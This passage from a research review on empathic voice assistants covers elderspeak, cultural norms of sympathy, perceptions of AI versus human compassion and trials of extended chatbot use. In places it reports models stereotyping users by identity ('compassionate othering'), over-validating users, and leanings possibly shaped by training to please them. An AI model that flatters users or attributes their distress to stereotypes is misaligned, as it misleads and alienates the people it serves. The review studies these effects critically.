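The rule covers only age and gender, not distress. A sob is evidence of what the speaker is going through now, while a female voice suggests membership in a group of billions of people who want different things. Responding to a sob therefore takes less guesswork, although a system can still misread it.

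Gender matters when an assistant recommends swimwear, but the assistant does not need to guess it. It can ask which styles the user wants, or offer both men's and women's styles. Guessing from the voice is easier to defend when asking is likely to fail, as with a child. Consent is a separate problem, because even when the guess is correct, the user may not have agreed to have their voice analyzed.

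### Patronizing speech to older people

Well-meant attempts to adapt to older people have often gone wrong. Many people address them in a simplified, often babyish way that researchers call elderspeak. García (2026), in *The two faces of elderspeak*, lists its typical features as slow speech, high pitch, exaggerated intonation, short sentences, endearments such as "sweetie", and "we" in place of "you". A nurse might say, "Alright dear, here comes our pill." According to some accounts, signs of age such as gray hair or voice quality can trigger elderspeak, and an empathetic voice system uses similar vocal cues.

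People use elderspeak even when listeners don't need it. The University of Kansas' *Elderspeak*, a guide written with the psychologist Susan Kemper, describes experiments in which young people gave map directions to older listeners. The young speakers switched to elderspeak even though the listeners showed no sign of difficulty. The listeners found the right places on the map but worried that they had misunderstood.

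Many older people dislike elderspeak. Friedland, Schönenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Elderspeak from the perspective of hospitalised geriatric patients*, showed 45 patients in a German hospital two videos of the same care scene, one in which the nurse used elderspeak and one in which she spoke neutrally. The patients' average age was 82, and none had a dementia diagnosis. Forty preferred the neutral version, four had no preference, and one preferred elderspeak because it made the patient feel comfortable and trusting. On a five-point scale, average agreement with "I feel treated disrespectfully" was 1.2 for neutral speech and 4.0 for elderspeak.

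Nine patients gave warmth or friendliness as a reason for preferring the neutral version, so designers can make a voice both respectful and kind. Some also said that familiarity matters. One would accept "my dear" from a nurse they had known for a long time, but not at the start. A voice assistant that uses endearments in its first conversation has no such relationship with the user.

The videos combined several features, so it's unclear which ones caused offense. Shaw, Ward and Weimar (2023), in *Do Older Adults Appraise Elderspeak Communication as Patronizing or Respectful*, examined the features separately. They played 41 clips of nursing staff talking to hospital patients with dementia to 31 older adults. The listeners found ten of the 11 features, including endearments and "we", more patronizing than neutral speech. The differences were smaller than in the German study. On a five-point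 scale, neutral clips averaged 1.7 for patronizing, and the features ranged from 2.1 to 2.9.

Elderspeak may also make care harder. Shaw, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Rejection of Care in Hospitalized Persons Living With Dementia*, observed 88 encounters between nursing staff and 16 patients. When the share of elderspeak in the staff's speech was 15 percentage points lower, the odds that the patient resisted care were 62 percent lower. The study was observational, and some staff may have used elderspeak because a patient was already resisting.

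García reports that shorter, simpler sentences can make instructions easier to follow, and that repetition and fuller explanations can improve comprehension. Some listeners find exaggerated intonation supportive, while others find that it hinders understanding. García argues that how these features combine matters most. A short sentence sounds like practical help in a neutral voice, but in a singsong voice it implies that the listener is incompetent. People with advanced dementia may need stronger cues that would insult someone in an early stage, so García recommends fitting speech to the person's abilities and preferences rather than to their age.

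If a user asks a voice system to repeat itself or keeps misunderstanding long sentences, the system has evidence of a need and can respond to it, whatever the user's age. An old-sounding voice alone is not evidence of that need. Similarly, Ambilduke and colleagues left out a separate personalization test for elderly speakers because deciding what those speakers should receive would require assumptions about their abilities.

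All these studies of elderspeak concern human speakers, and older users may react differently to a machine. *GrandGuard* (2026), a set of safety tests and safeguards for chatbots used by older people, already lists elderspeak as a hazard, under infantilization and condescension. ParaS2S penalizes a condescending tone too, but its age questions use only the labels "adult" and "child", so its scores can't show whether a model talks down to older adults in particular.

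### What the three speakers should hear

None of the three people who say "I got the results back today" has asked for an answer suited to their age or gender. Under the request-only rule, the assistant should not assume that the older man's results are medical and the child's are from a spelling test. It can ask both of them, "How did it go?" The assumptions might often be right, but a cheerful question about spelling would be painful for a child who has just had a blood test.

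The young woman's tears justify a different answer because they are evidence about her as an individual. They could still come from grief or relief, so the assistant could say "That sounds like a lot. Do you want to tell me what they said?" in a quiet voice. It should give the same reply to a man who sounded the same way.

If the older man then says that he has cancer and doesn't understand the treatment, the assistant should explain it in plain sentences and offer to repeat anything he missed. It should speak at a normal pitch and address him as "you" rather than "dear". If the child says the same thing, the assistant has good reason to go beyond the rule. It should use words a child can follow and ask whether a parent or another trusted adult is nearby.

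## Cultural differences in what counts as sympathy

Suppose the older man says his results were bad, and the system correctly recognizes that he is sad. It could reply, "This is terrible news, and I'm so sorry," or "There's a lot the doctors can still do, and you're not facing this alone." Each reply would comfort some people and irritate others, depending partly on where they grew up.

### Staying with the pain or looking past it

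The best-studied contrast is between Americans and Germans. *Focusing on the negative* (Koopmann-Holm and Tsai, 2014) found that American sympathy cards contain more positive and less negative content than German ones. Stanford News' *People from different cultures express sympathy differently* (2015) quotes "Words will not lighten a heavy heart" from a German card and "Memories will bring comfort" from an American one.

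Shops may not stock what people would choose, so the two researchers also asked students to imagine that an acquaintance's father had died. Americans felt less comfortable than Germans with focusing on the negative. They also wanted more strongly to avoid negative feelings, which helped explain the difference.

A further experiment tested whether the wish affects the choice of card. The researchers randomly assigned American and German participants to push negative images away or pull them closer. In both countries, people who had pushed the images away were less likely to pick a card that focused on the loss. Nationality therefore seems to affect the choice partly through an attitude that also varies among individuals. A system could ask users about that attitude without knowing their nationality.

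The cards people prefer to send could differ from the ones they prefer to receive. Koopman-Holm, Bruchmann and colleagues (2021), in *What constitutes a compassionate response?*, asked 152 Americans and 315 Germans how comforting they would find various cards. Americans found negative content less comforting than Germans did, and positive content more comforting. The wish to avoid negative feelings explained only part of this gap. However, participants were rating cards for a study, and recently bereaved people may want something else.

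Ideas of compassion differ among Western countries, not only between West and East. In *Compassion in Mexico and the United States*, Hernandez, Llerena and colleagues (2025) had people repeatedly choose the image that looked most like a compassionate face, then combined each country's choices into one picture. The Mexican picture showed more sadness and less happiness than the American one. According to their review of earlier work, people in Germany and China also imagine a compassionate face as more sad than happy, while people in Ecuador imagine about as much of each. The United States is the exception among these countries, so an assistant with an American idea of warmth could sound too cheerful in many places.

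### Excitement, calm and concern

Cultures also differ in which pleasant feelings they value. Koopmann-Holm and Tsai, in *The Cultural Shaping of Compassion*, explain that many Americans value excitement and enthusiasm, which help people change their surroundings. In East Asia, where people learn to adjust to others, calm and peacefulness are more desirable. In each place, people make a better impression when they show the feelings their culture values.

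This could matter if the man's results are good. Dindar and colleagues trained Sympatheia to match an excited user's energy and celebrate. That fits the American ideal, but a user who values calm might prefer a quiet "I'm so glad."

Cultures may even differ in how they combine concern for a person with understanding of what that person feels. In experiments described in the same chapter, participants watched someone experience social pain, such as rejection. British participants felt more concern for the person, while East Asian participants were better at identifying what the person felt. A benchmark that rewards expressions of concern would rate the British participants as more empathetic, despite the East Asian participants' greater accuracy.

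### When asking for support adds to the stress

Many caring replies, such as "Do you want to tell me what they said?", invite the user to talk, which suits some cultures better than others. In *Culture and Social Support*, a review of research on Asians, Asian Americans and European Americans, Kim, Sherman and Taylor (2008) distinguish explicit from implicit support. Explicit support means telling others about a problem and receiving advice, practical help or comfort. Implicit support is the comfort of being with people one is close to, or just thinking about them, without discussing the problem.

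Asians and Asian Americans reported seeking explicit support less often than European Americans did. Researchers tested whether this was because people expected others to help without being asked, believed they should solve their own problems, or worried that asking could harm relationships. Only worries about relationships, such as burdening others or losing face, accounted for the difference.

Laboratory behavior fits this explanation. One member of each couple prepared a stressful speech while the other worked on a puzzle. Asian Americans asked their partner for more help when the partner's puzzle was easy than when it was hard. European Americans asked equally often in both cases.

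Another experiment measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in students who gave a speech and took an arithmetic test. Beforehand, some wrote a letter asking people close to them for advice and support, and others wrote about what they valued in a group they were close to. Asian Americans had less stress and lower cortisol after writing about the group, while European Americans did after writing the letter. Asian Americans who wrote the letter had higher cortisol than those who did a neutral writing task, so asking for help seems to have added to their stress.

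A week-long diary study had more mixed results. Korean students were more satisfied on days when they had contact with more people, whether or not they discussed their problem, but discussing it was associated with more regret and shame. European American students were more satisfied only when they had talked with more people about their problem. These are correlations, and a bad day could affect both whom people talk to and how they feel.

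It is unclear how far these findings apply to machines. A voice assistant has no task of its own to interrupt, so someone who avoids burdening friends might find it easier to confide in. But the students in the cortisol experiment found even writing a letter stressful, so confiding in a machine might be stressful too. An assistant can reduce this risk by making disclosure optional, for example by saying, "We can talk about it, or about something else if you'd rather."

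### How models expect people to express emotion

Nearly all research on whether AI models follow such norms uses written text. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six text models with a study of 598 European Americans and Latin Americans. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, Phi 4, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 32B.

The study distinguishes socially engaging emotions, such as friendliness and guilt, which connect people, from disengaging ones, such as pride and anger, which assert the individual. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express 12 emotions in four everyday situations. Each model answered the same questions 190 times in the role of a person from the United States, Mexico or Chile.

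| Comparison | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| European Americans | Disengaging emotions stronger | Engaging emotions stronger, in all six |
| Latin Americans | Engaging emotions stronger | Engaging emotions stronger, in all six |
| Effective number of ratings used, US | 4.94 | 2.79 on average |
| Effective number of ratings used, Mexico | 5.26 | 3.30 on average |
| Effective number of ratings used, Chile | 5.26 | 3.23 on average |

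All six models therefore got the Latin American pattern right and reversed the European American one, even though their training data probably contains far more text by Americans. The European Americans did express friendliness more strongly than pride, as the models predicted. But the models exaggerated such differences among pleasant emotions, so their predictions favored engaging emotions overall. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that training models to please users may contribute to this. A table in the paper swaps the labels for anger and guilt. This may be a misprint, but if the analysis used those labels, the results would need rechecking.

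The last three rows measure variety. A group that split its answers evenly between two ratings would have an effective number of 2, and one that used all six equally would have an effective number of 6. People from the same country gave a wide range of answers, while each model mostly repeated a few. Raising the models' temperature, a setting that makes output more random, did not reliably bring their answers closer to people's.

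In another test, the models had to choose which of two emotions a person would express more strongly. Five of the six still favored engaging emotions for the American, and only Gemini switched, so the error doesn't come only from the rating scale.

The experiment measured beliefs about how people express emotion, and a model with wrong beliefs could still comfort someone well. But the beliefs could plausibly affect its replies. If the older man is angry that his doctor missed the illness, a model that expects friendliness might try to soften his anger when he wants someone to agree that it is justified.

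### Replies to users with a stated background

In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, Malik, Sabri and colleagues (2025) tested replies more directly. They had four text models (Llama-3-70B, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) respond to 300 people's accounts of emotional experiences. They described the user to each model with 315 combinations of age, culture and gender, some of which left out one or more of these attributes.

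An automatic scoring system rated the replies from 0 to 2 on how strongly they reacted to the user's feelings, how well they interpreted the situation and how far they explored what the user had left unsaid. When culture was the only detail given, all four models' replies scored lower on empathy for users from Confucian cultures than for any other group. Malik and colleagues also found that Llama used the words "filial" and "piety" unusually often with Confucian users. The model was responding to the cultural label as well as to the person's story, though someone grieving for a father might welcome a thought about a child's duty to a parent.

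When the user was described only as 55 or older, Llama's score for exploring feelings fell by 0.67 points. When the description could also include culture and gender, the effect of age almost disappeared. A test that varies one trait at a time may therefore poorly predict how a model responds to, say, an older Korean man.

Automatic scoring is another reason for caution, because *SPLIT* (2026), which studied empathy in English and Ukrainian replies, found that AI ratings agreed only weakly with people's and tended to be higher. The descriptions of users in Malik's study also did not depend on who had written the accounts, so a "Confucian" user might be telling a story from a student in Europe. The study therefore shows how models react to a label, but provides little evidence of how well they understand people from China or Korea.

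In *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, Turdubaeva and Lee (2026) asked six text models to name the emotion in 5,250 accounts from 15 countries. The models answered in turn as a person from each country, but the assumed nationality made little difference to accuracy. The account's origin mattered more, with GPT-4o averaging about 62 percent accuracy on accounts from China and Zambia, compared with about 75 percent overall. The accounts date from the 1990s and many are translations, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a company that adds "the user is Chinese" to its instructions shouldn't expect the model to understand Chinese users better.

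### Benchmarks for style and for culturally distinct emotions

Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, tested whether models can choose the style of reply that suits a country. They had OpenAI's o3 model write 48 short conversations, each with five possible replies that gave the same message in different styles, for example from proud to humble. They checked every reply and lightly edited about 30. Annotators from eight countries then picked the most suitable replies. Five models matched their choices 64 percent of the time for the United States and the Netherlands, but only 49 percent for India and 52 percent for Japan.

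These scores are less impressive than they look, and the gaps between countries are less certain. A model's choice counted as correct if it fell within the range of styles that a country's annotators accepted. In one of the paper's examples, three of the five replies fall in that range, so a random guess would be right 60 percent of the time. Each country had only three annotators. If they disagreed, the range became wider and the test easier, so part of the gap between countries may come from who took part. The conversations also cover situations such as offering food and giving critical feedback, which call for different skills from comforting someone.

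A reply can also be unsuitable because the model misjudges what an event means to the user. White lanterns suggest mourning to many people in East Asia, while people elsewhere may find them peaceful or festive. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Tears or Cheers?*, collected 1,566 scenarios of this kind in English, some with pictures, and translated them into six other languages. Native speakers of each language chose which of 14 emotions the scene would evoke, and 17 models tried to predict their choices. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average accuracy on the text scenarios, at 47 percent, with 58 percent in English and 36 percent in Japanese.

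The models also predicted energetic emotions too often and quiet ones too rarely. An assistant that did the same might respond to contentment as if it were excitement. But Dai and colleagues kept only scenarios for which AI models had predicted different emotions in different languages. The scores therefore apply to unusually hard cases and don't show how often such misunderstandings happen in ordinary conversation.

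Prompting a model in the local language doesn't always bring its answers closer to those of local people. One model, Gemma3-27B, matched Japanese speakers' answers 30 percent of the time with Japanese prompts, 44 percent with English prompts and 39 percent with Arabic ones. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that all six of their models matched Latin Americans better when questioned in English than in Spanish. A company that translates its assistant into Spanish may therefore have to check separately whether its sympathy suits Spanish speakers.

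### The risk of comforting by accent

It would be stereotyping to use these studies to make the assistant dwell on the loss when a user has a German accent and look on the bright side when the accent is American. This approach would also often fail, even if the studies' averages were correct.

Suppose 70 percent of Germans and 40 percent of Americans prefer a reply that acknowledges their pain, and the rest prefer a hopeful one. In a group with equal numbers of Germans and Americans, acknowledging everyone's pain would suit 55 percent of people. Giving Germans that reply and Americans the hopeful one would raise this to only 65 percent, so more than a third would still get the reply they didn't prefer. The gain would be even smaller if the system inferred nationality from accent and made mistakes. In the voice-swap study by Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues, models identified accents barely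 better than chance.

Accent is also an unreliable sign of culture. Kim and colleagues report that later-generation Asian Americans differed less from European Americans than immigrants did, so people who share an ancestry may want different kinds of support. A foreign accent gives some indication of where a person learned to speak, but much less of what they want to hear after decades in another country. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn that class, region, generation and migration also shape emotional expression, and caution against using their results as a template for treating anyone.

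Sympathy can carry a stereotype. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied this with six text models, including Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B. They added a sentence such as "I'm Muslim", "I'm White" or "I'm a teacher" to the start of social media posts about distress or suicidal thoughts. The rest of each post stayed the same and never mentioned the writer's identity.

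When the sentence named a marginalized group, several models more often blamed the writer's distress on hardship related to their identity. These guesses often appeared in otherwise kind replies. Differences in how the models handled suicide risk were small on average, so checking safety alone would have missed the problem. Goel and colleagues call the pattern compassionate othering, a term from research on how medical students describe refugee patients.

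The models' guesses were somewhat reasonable. A person who begins a message with "I'm an immigrant" may mention it because it matters, and a human reader might make the same connection. But people don't choose to include their accent, so it doesn't suggest that their background is relevant. If the older man has a Nigerian accent but has lived in the same city for forty years, "It must be so hard to go through this far from home" could baffle him.

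Adapting only on request would avoid such remarks, but it can't make an assistant culturally neutral, because a default reply also follows some norm, often an American one. The assistant can start with a brief acknowledgment and adapt to the answer. If the man says he doesn't want to hear that everything will be fine, that is a better guide to what he wants than his accent.

### Tone in spoken replies

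Research on culturally suitable tone has barely begun. *AEQ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for empathy in models that process speech, uses only English and acknowledges that what counts as suitable support and natural delivery varies among cultures.

In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (August 2026), Zhou, Atmaja and Sakti describe a method for tuning a synthetic voice to each listener. The system speaks the same sentence with several combinations of valence and arousal, and the listener picks the versions that best express a given emotion, such as sadness. The system then blends the chosen combinations, adds small random changes and plays new versions. Listeners were usually satisfied within three rounds.

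Ten Chinese, ten Indonesian and ten Japanese participants tuned the voice for seven emotions. The Japanese participants tended to choose less energetic versions of negative emotions and stronger versions of positive ones. Fifteen of the 30 took part in a blind comparison and preferred their own settings to ones based on American recordings 76 percent of the time. Another 15 people, who had not tuned the voice, preferred their national group's average settings to the American ones 65 to 70 percent of the time.

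The groups are too small to establish national preferences. The advantage of individual tuning over group averages is also uncertain, because different people made the two comparisons. All the speech was in English, and the emotions included anger and sleepiness but no tone of comfort. Listeners judged how well a voice expressed an emotion, but someone who recognizes sadness in a voice may not want to hear it from an assistant. Researchers could adapt the method by having people choose among several ways of saying "I'm so sorry." The system would learn each person's preference from their choices, without guessing where they come from.

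## How people judge sympathy that comes from a machine

Even a reply that suits someone well may feel different once they remember that a machine produced it. Suppose the older man has had bad results and reads, "I'm so sorry. Anyone would be frightened by that." He may find the message kind, but less so if he knows software wrote it, and he might have preferred to hear from a person. Researchers have studied all these reactions, but nearly always with written replies.

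### When people don't know who wrote the reply

Readers who don't know the source usually find AI replies more caring than human ones. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that combined 19 comparisons, all of which favored AI, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. With a difference that large, a randomly chosen AI reply would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one about 65 percent of the time.

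People have rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate than human ones. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people in Canada and the United States. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by GPT-4 and one by a person, and rated both for compassion from 1 to 5. In the first experiment, the human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten writers recruited online. GPT-4 averaged 4.08 and the people 3.50. GPT-4 led by 0.85 points for bad experiences and 0.32 for good ones. In later experiments, trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line wrote the human replies, and GPT-4 still led.

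Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the wording. They had three text models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5) and people with a background in psychology answer 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Readers rated the models' replies 0.37 to 0.45 standard deviations more empathic than the human replies. Length can't explain the difference, because GPT-4 Turbo and the human writers both averaged 234 words and the other two models wrote less.

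Most of the models' replies restated what the person had said, told them their feelings made sense, and then moved on to advice and information. This sequence appeared in 88 to 92 percent of the models' replies and 61 percent of the human ones. The models never claimed to have been through something similar, and they seldom asked questions. GPT-4 Turbo asked one in about 6 percent of its replies. Someone who rates a single message may not notice the lack of a question, but in a conversation, a model that never asks how something went has to base its replies on guesses about the outcome.

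AI also does better on some kinds of empathy than on others. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), 641 people rated advice to a friend facing a breakup. GPT-4's advice scored 0.50 standard deviations higher than human advice on recognizing the friend's feelings (cognitive empathy) and 0.34 higher on wanting to support the friend (close to sympathy). It had no advantage on seeming to share the friend's feelings (affective empathy). A second experiment with 500 people gave the same pattern. The team had told GPT-4 to sound human and used the 50 texts that earlier readers found most human, so an ordinary chatbot's advice might get different ratings.

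### When people know

Telling people which replies come from AI reduces its lead. Ovsyannikova and colleagues hid the source from some participants and disclosed it to others:

| Human writers | Participants | GPT-4's lead in compassion, source hidden | GPT-4's lead in compassion, source disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five best of ten recruited online | 54 | 0.58 | Not tested |
| Five best of ten recruited online | 197 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
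| Crisis-line volunteers | 247 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Crisis-line volunteers | 58 | Not tested | 0.50 |

In the larger experiment with crisis-line volunteers, disclosing who wrote each reply cut GPT-4's lead by more than half, though participants still picked its reply as better 62 percent of the time. Participants saw both labels side by side, so they may have judged the AI more harshly, the volunteers more generously, or both.

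Researchers can separate the effect of a reply's wording from the effect of its label by presenting both human and AI replies under each label. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) did this in *AI can help people feel heard*, with people who had described a difficult situation of their own and then received a reply. Replies by Microsoft's Bing Chat made them feel more heard than human replies did, but labeling either kind of reply as AI made them feel less heard. The two effects roughly canceled out, so when the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by the machine and by the person.

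Hebrew University's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) summarizes nine studies by Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues, with more than 6,000 participants. People rated the same AI-generated messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. According to Festor and colleagues, the AI label mainly made the writer seem less able to share the person's feelings and less motivated to help, but had less effect on how well the writer seemed to understand them.

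Festor's own experiments found a weaker effect. In the first, the label saying whether a person or an AI wrote the advice made no significant difference to any rating. Participants may have overlooked it, since the team excluded 288 of the 931 because they couldn't correctly recall their instructions. In the second, every page repeated the label next to a picture of a person or a robot. Participants rated advice labelled as AI-written 0.31 points lower in quality on a five-point scale, and 0.33 points lower on sharing the friend's feelings.

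The label's effect on the other two ratings was not significant at the team's strict threshold (p < .01) but would have been at the usual one (p < .05). The paper concludes that people judge empathy mainly by the words. This is consistent with the quality ratings, which GPT-4's wording raised by 0.59 points, nearly twice as much as the AI label lowered them. But the participants were imagining someone else's breakup, and a person in distress may care more about who is answering.

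### Why an AI label makes words seem less caring

One explanation is that people value sympathy partly for the effort it takes to give. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* describes the view that a friend who sits through a hard conversation shows that the other person matters to them by giving up time and emotional energy. A chatbot gives up neither, and it could send the same message to a million people at once.

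In all four studies in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants who knew whether a reply came from AI or a person said that the AI had put in more effort than the human writers. This result doesn't fit the explanation that people prefer human empathy simply because they think it takes more effort. The participants may have been judging how thorough the text looked, or answering as if the AI were a person.

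Perceived effort seemed to matter more when a reply came from a person. In one study, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with an empathy rating 1.00 point higher for human replies and 0.59 points higher for AI replies. These are correlations, and people may see more effort in a reply because it seems caring.

Another explanation is that people doubt the words are sincere. This would explain why participants in the study by Rubin's team found replies labeled as human less empathic the more they suspected that the writer had used AI to edit them. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found something similar among 1,050 people. Compared with advice credited to a human, advice credited to AI scored 0.27 standard deviations lower on empathy, and advice credited to a human working with AI scored 0.26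 lower.

The same participants also found the AI-labeled advice 0.28 standard deviations less reliable. Reliability has little to do with sincerity, so part of the label's effect may come from a general distrust of AI. If so, the label might have less effect on how people judge an assistant they already trust in other matters.

A machine's lack of shared experience is harder to overcome. In a second sample collected by Gueorguieva and colleagues, 68 percent of well-liked human replies on Reddit mentioned the writer's own experience. A widow who tells a grieving man "I remember that first week" gives him evidence that she knows what he is feeling. A model could generate the same sentence, but it would be false, and a reader who knew a model wrote it would have no reason to believe it.

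### Whom people choose

People tend to choose human sympathy even though they rate AI sympathy more highly. Wenger and colleagues had participants choose repeatedly between a human reply and an AI reply, both accurately labelled. In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in situations such as finding out that their father had died. They chose the human reply 57, 58 and 62 percent of the time.

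In the fourth study, 148 people described six of their own experiences and chose whether they wanted a human or an AI to reply to each. They later received one reply from each source they had chosen at least once, written for them by a stranger or by GPT-4o. They chose the human 58 percent of the time, but 26 percent of them chose AI for most of their experiences.

Participants nevertheless rated the AI replies higher, by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale when the human writers were undergraduate research assistants. The gap fell to about 0.2 when the team used carefully selected human replies, including some by crisis responders, and was 0.26 in the study of people's own experiences. Much of AI's advantage therefore depends on comparing it with average human writers, and none of the studies compared its replies with those of a friend.

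Participants in these studies rated replies only from a source they had just chosen, so they may have used the AI when they were already open to it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested this by asking people to choose a partner and then assigning one at random. The 944 people in the final sample spent five minutes discussing a recent emotional experience by text with either another participant or a model (GPT-4o in one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 in the other). Everyone knew which kind of partner they had.

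Only people who had asked for the AI rated its support as better than a human's. A company that replaces its human helpline with a chatbot therefore can't count on getting the high ratings reported in most published studies, because some of its callers will have wanted a person. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it in future, even if they had originally asked for a human.

The study also found that people expected a human to be more supportive than AI, by 0.43 standard deviations on average, but also more judgmental, by 0.71. Both expectations strongly predicted whether they chose a human or AI. Someone may therefore choose a machine because they are too ashamed of the problem to tell a person, even if they think the machine's sympathy is worth less.

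### What a voice adds

There is much less evidence on spoken sympathy, which Wenger and colleagues list among the questions their work leaves open. In one of the few experiments, *Perception of Empathy in Mental Health Care Through Voice-Based Conversational Agent Prototypes* (2025), Sanjeewa, Iyer and colleagues used speech software to make nine synthetic helpline agents intended to convey low, medium or high empathy. Each of 306 Australian psychology students listened to three of them in staged conversations with a caller and rated the agents' empathy.

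The students rated the high-empathy agents higher than the low-empathy ones, but the differences were barely significant (p = .048 on one scale and .04 on the other). They couldn't reliably tell the medium agents from either. Designers can therefore make a synthetic voice seem more empathic, but listeners may miss moderate differences that seem obvious to the designers. With only nine agents, one especially likeable voice could have affected the result.

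All nine voices were female, partly because helpline staff thought female voices convey a wider range of empathy. Women gave somewhat higher ratings than men on one of the two scales, and ratings also varied with ethnic background. Sanjeewa and colleagues suggest tailoring expressions of empathy to users' demographics. But that would risk stereotyping, and the evidence comes from students who were only listening to someone else's call.

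Some people dislike a machine's attempts at empathy even in text. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026) had 100 employees of a US technology company discuss a stressful work situation with a text chatbot based on GPT-4o. In written comments afterward, some called its empathy annoying and others kind. One participant liked being able to vent "without fear of judgment", while another received "lots of validation" and would have preferred to be challenged.

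Speech could make such annoyance worse, because a listener can't skip unwanted comfort as a reader can, and must either interrupt or wait for it to end. GPT-4o's replies in the second sample of Gueorguieva and colleagues averaged 179 words, which would take more than a minute to say aloud. If a voice assistant restated the older man's problem and validated his feelings at that length several times in one conversation, it might soon sound scripted.

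AI's lead over human writers may not carry over to speech either. The Toronto volunteers who lost to GPT-4 were trained to help callers by telephone, but the experiment had them write. On a call, they could have lowered their voices or stayed silent while someone cried. A synthetic voice can imitate some of this, but none of these studies compared AI with people speaking aloud. Tone might help AI seem to share a feeling, something its written advice did no better than people's. It might also make the same words sound false if listeners hear a catch in the voice and know that no emotion caused it.

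Disclosure might also matter less if the voice sounds fully human, because listeners may forget a single announcement at the start. A slightly artificial voice reminds them of its source with every sentence, much as the robot picture did on every page of Festor's second experiment.

A very human voice could also remove one reason people choose a machine, which is that they expect it to judge them less. Participants in Shi's experiments expected this of AI, but they were typing to it. The older man might tell a plain synthetic voice that he ignored his symptoms for months, but hesitate to tell one that sighs.

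## Effects of repeated use on loneliness, dependence and judgment

If the older man finds a voice assistant comforting on the day of his results, he may talk to it again the next evening, and most evenings after that. Ratings of single replies can't show whether this habit is good for him. That depends partly on whether he still calls his daughter and whether the assistant tells him when he is wrong. Trials that follow people for several weeks give some evidence, though most used text rather than voice.

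### Four weeks of voice or text

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the main trial of voice, by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They gave people ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also assigned a type of conversation: personal (such as reflecting on a treasured memory), non-personal (such as learning to budget) or open-ended. Both voices ran on Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's speech language model at the time. Written instructions made the neutral voice more distant and professional than the default, and the other more engaging.

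The trial measured loneliness, socializing with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Among the 981 people who finished, neither the assigned mode nor the assigned conversation type had a significant effect on any of the four. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

The lack of a significant effect doesn't show that voice and text are equally safe. Each mode had about 327 people, so the trial could easily have missed differences smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations. People in the voice groups could also type. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 1,558 did not complete the study, which could hide harm or benefit if they reacted differently from those who stayed.

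Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show what would have happened without one. On average, participants were less lonely and socialized less after four weeks. Either change might have come from the chatbot, the season or being in a study.

An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), was more favorable to voice. It reported that among people with equal usage time, those assigned to either voice were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than those assigned to text. With longer use, however, people assigned to the neutral voice appeared to socialize less and show more problematic use than those assigned to text.

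Comparing people with equal usage time can mislead, because the voice can affect how long people talk. Suppose an engaging voice draws contented people into long conversations, while only very lonely people spend as long typing. Among heavy users, the voice group would look less lonely than the text group even if the voice had no effect on anyone's loneliness. It is safer to rely on the later analysis, which found no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

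### Why heavy use is hard to interpret

The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is similarly hard to interpret. Talking to a chatbot for hours may leave less time for friends, but people may also do it because their friends have moved away. Phang and colleagues found that people's loneliness and dependence at the start of the study helped predict how they were doing at the end. Fang and colleagues found more dependence and problematic use among people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially attracted to it, but either could have led to the other.

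Among the 10% of participants who used the chatbot most, socializing fell significantly, and dependence and problematic use rose. The most common condition in this group was the engaging voice with no set topic. This suggests that an engaging voice may encourage long use when people can choose the topic, but the group had only about 98 people across nine conditions.

Phang and colleagues also searched more than 3 million ordinary ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotion, using automated classifiers. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations from late 2024, most signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. They were slightly more common with the older Standard Voice Mode, a cascaded system that discarded most vocal cues, than with Advanced Voice Mode. Speaking may encourage emotional conversation whether or not the model can detect tone, or people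 may choose voice when they already want to talk about something personal.

Emotional use was concentrated in a small group. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, most showed a given sign of emotion rarely or never, while a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. Over time, the rate stayed level or fell for most users but rose for some. In a survey with 4,076 responses, a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, and those who did had more emotional conversations. An average over all users could therefore look reassuring even if a small group became dependent.

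### A month with a friendlier model

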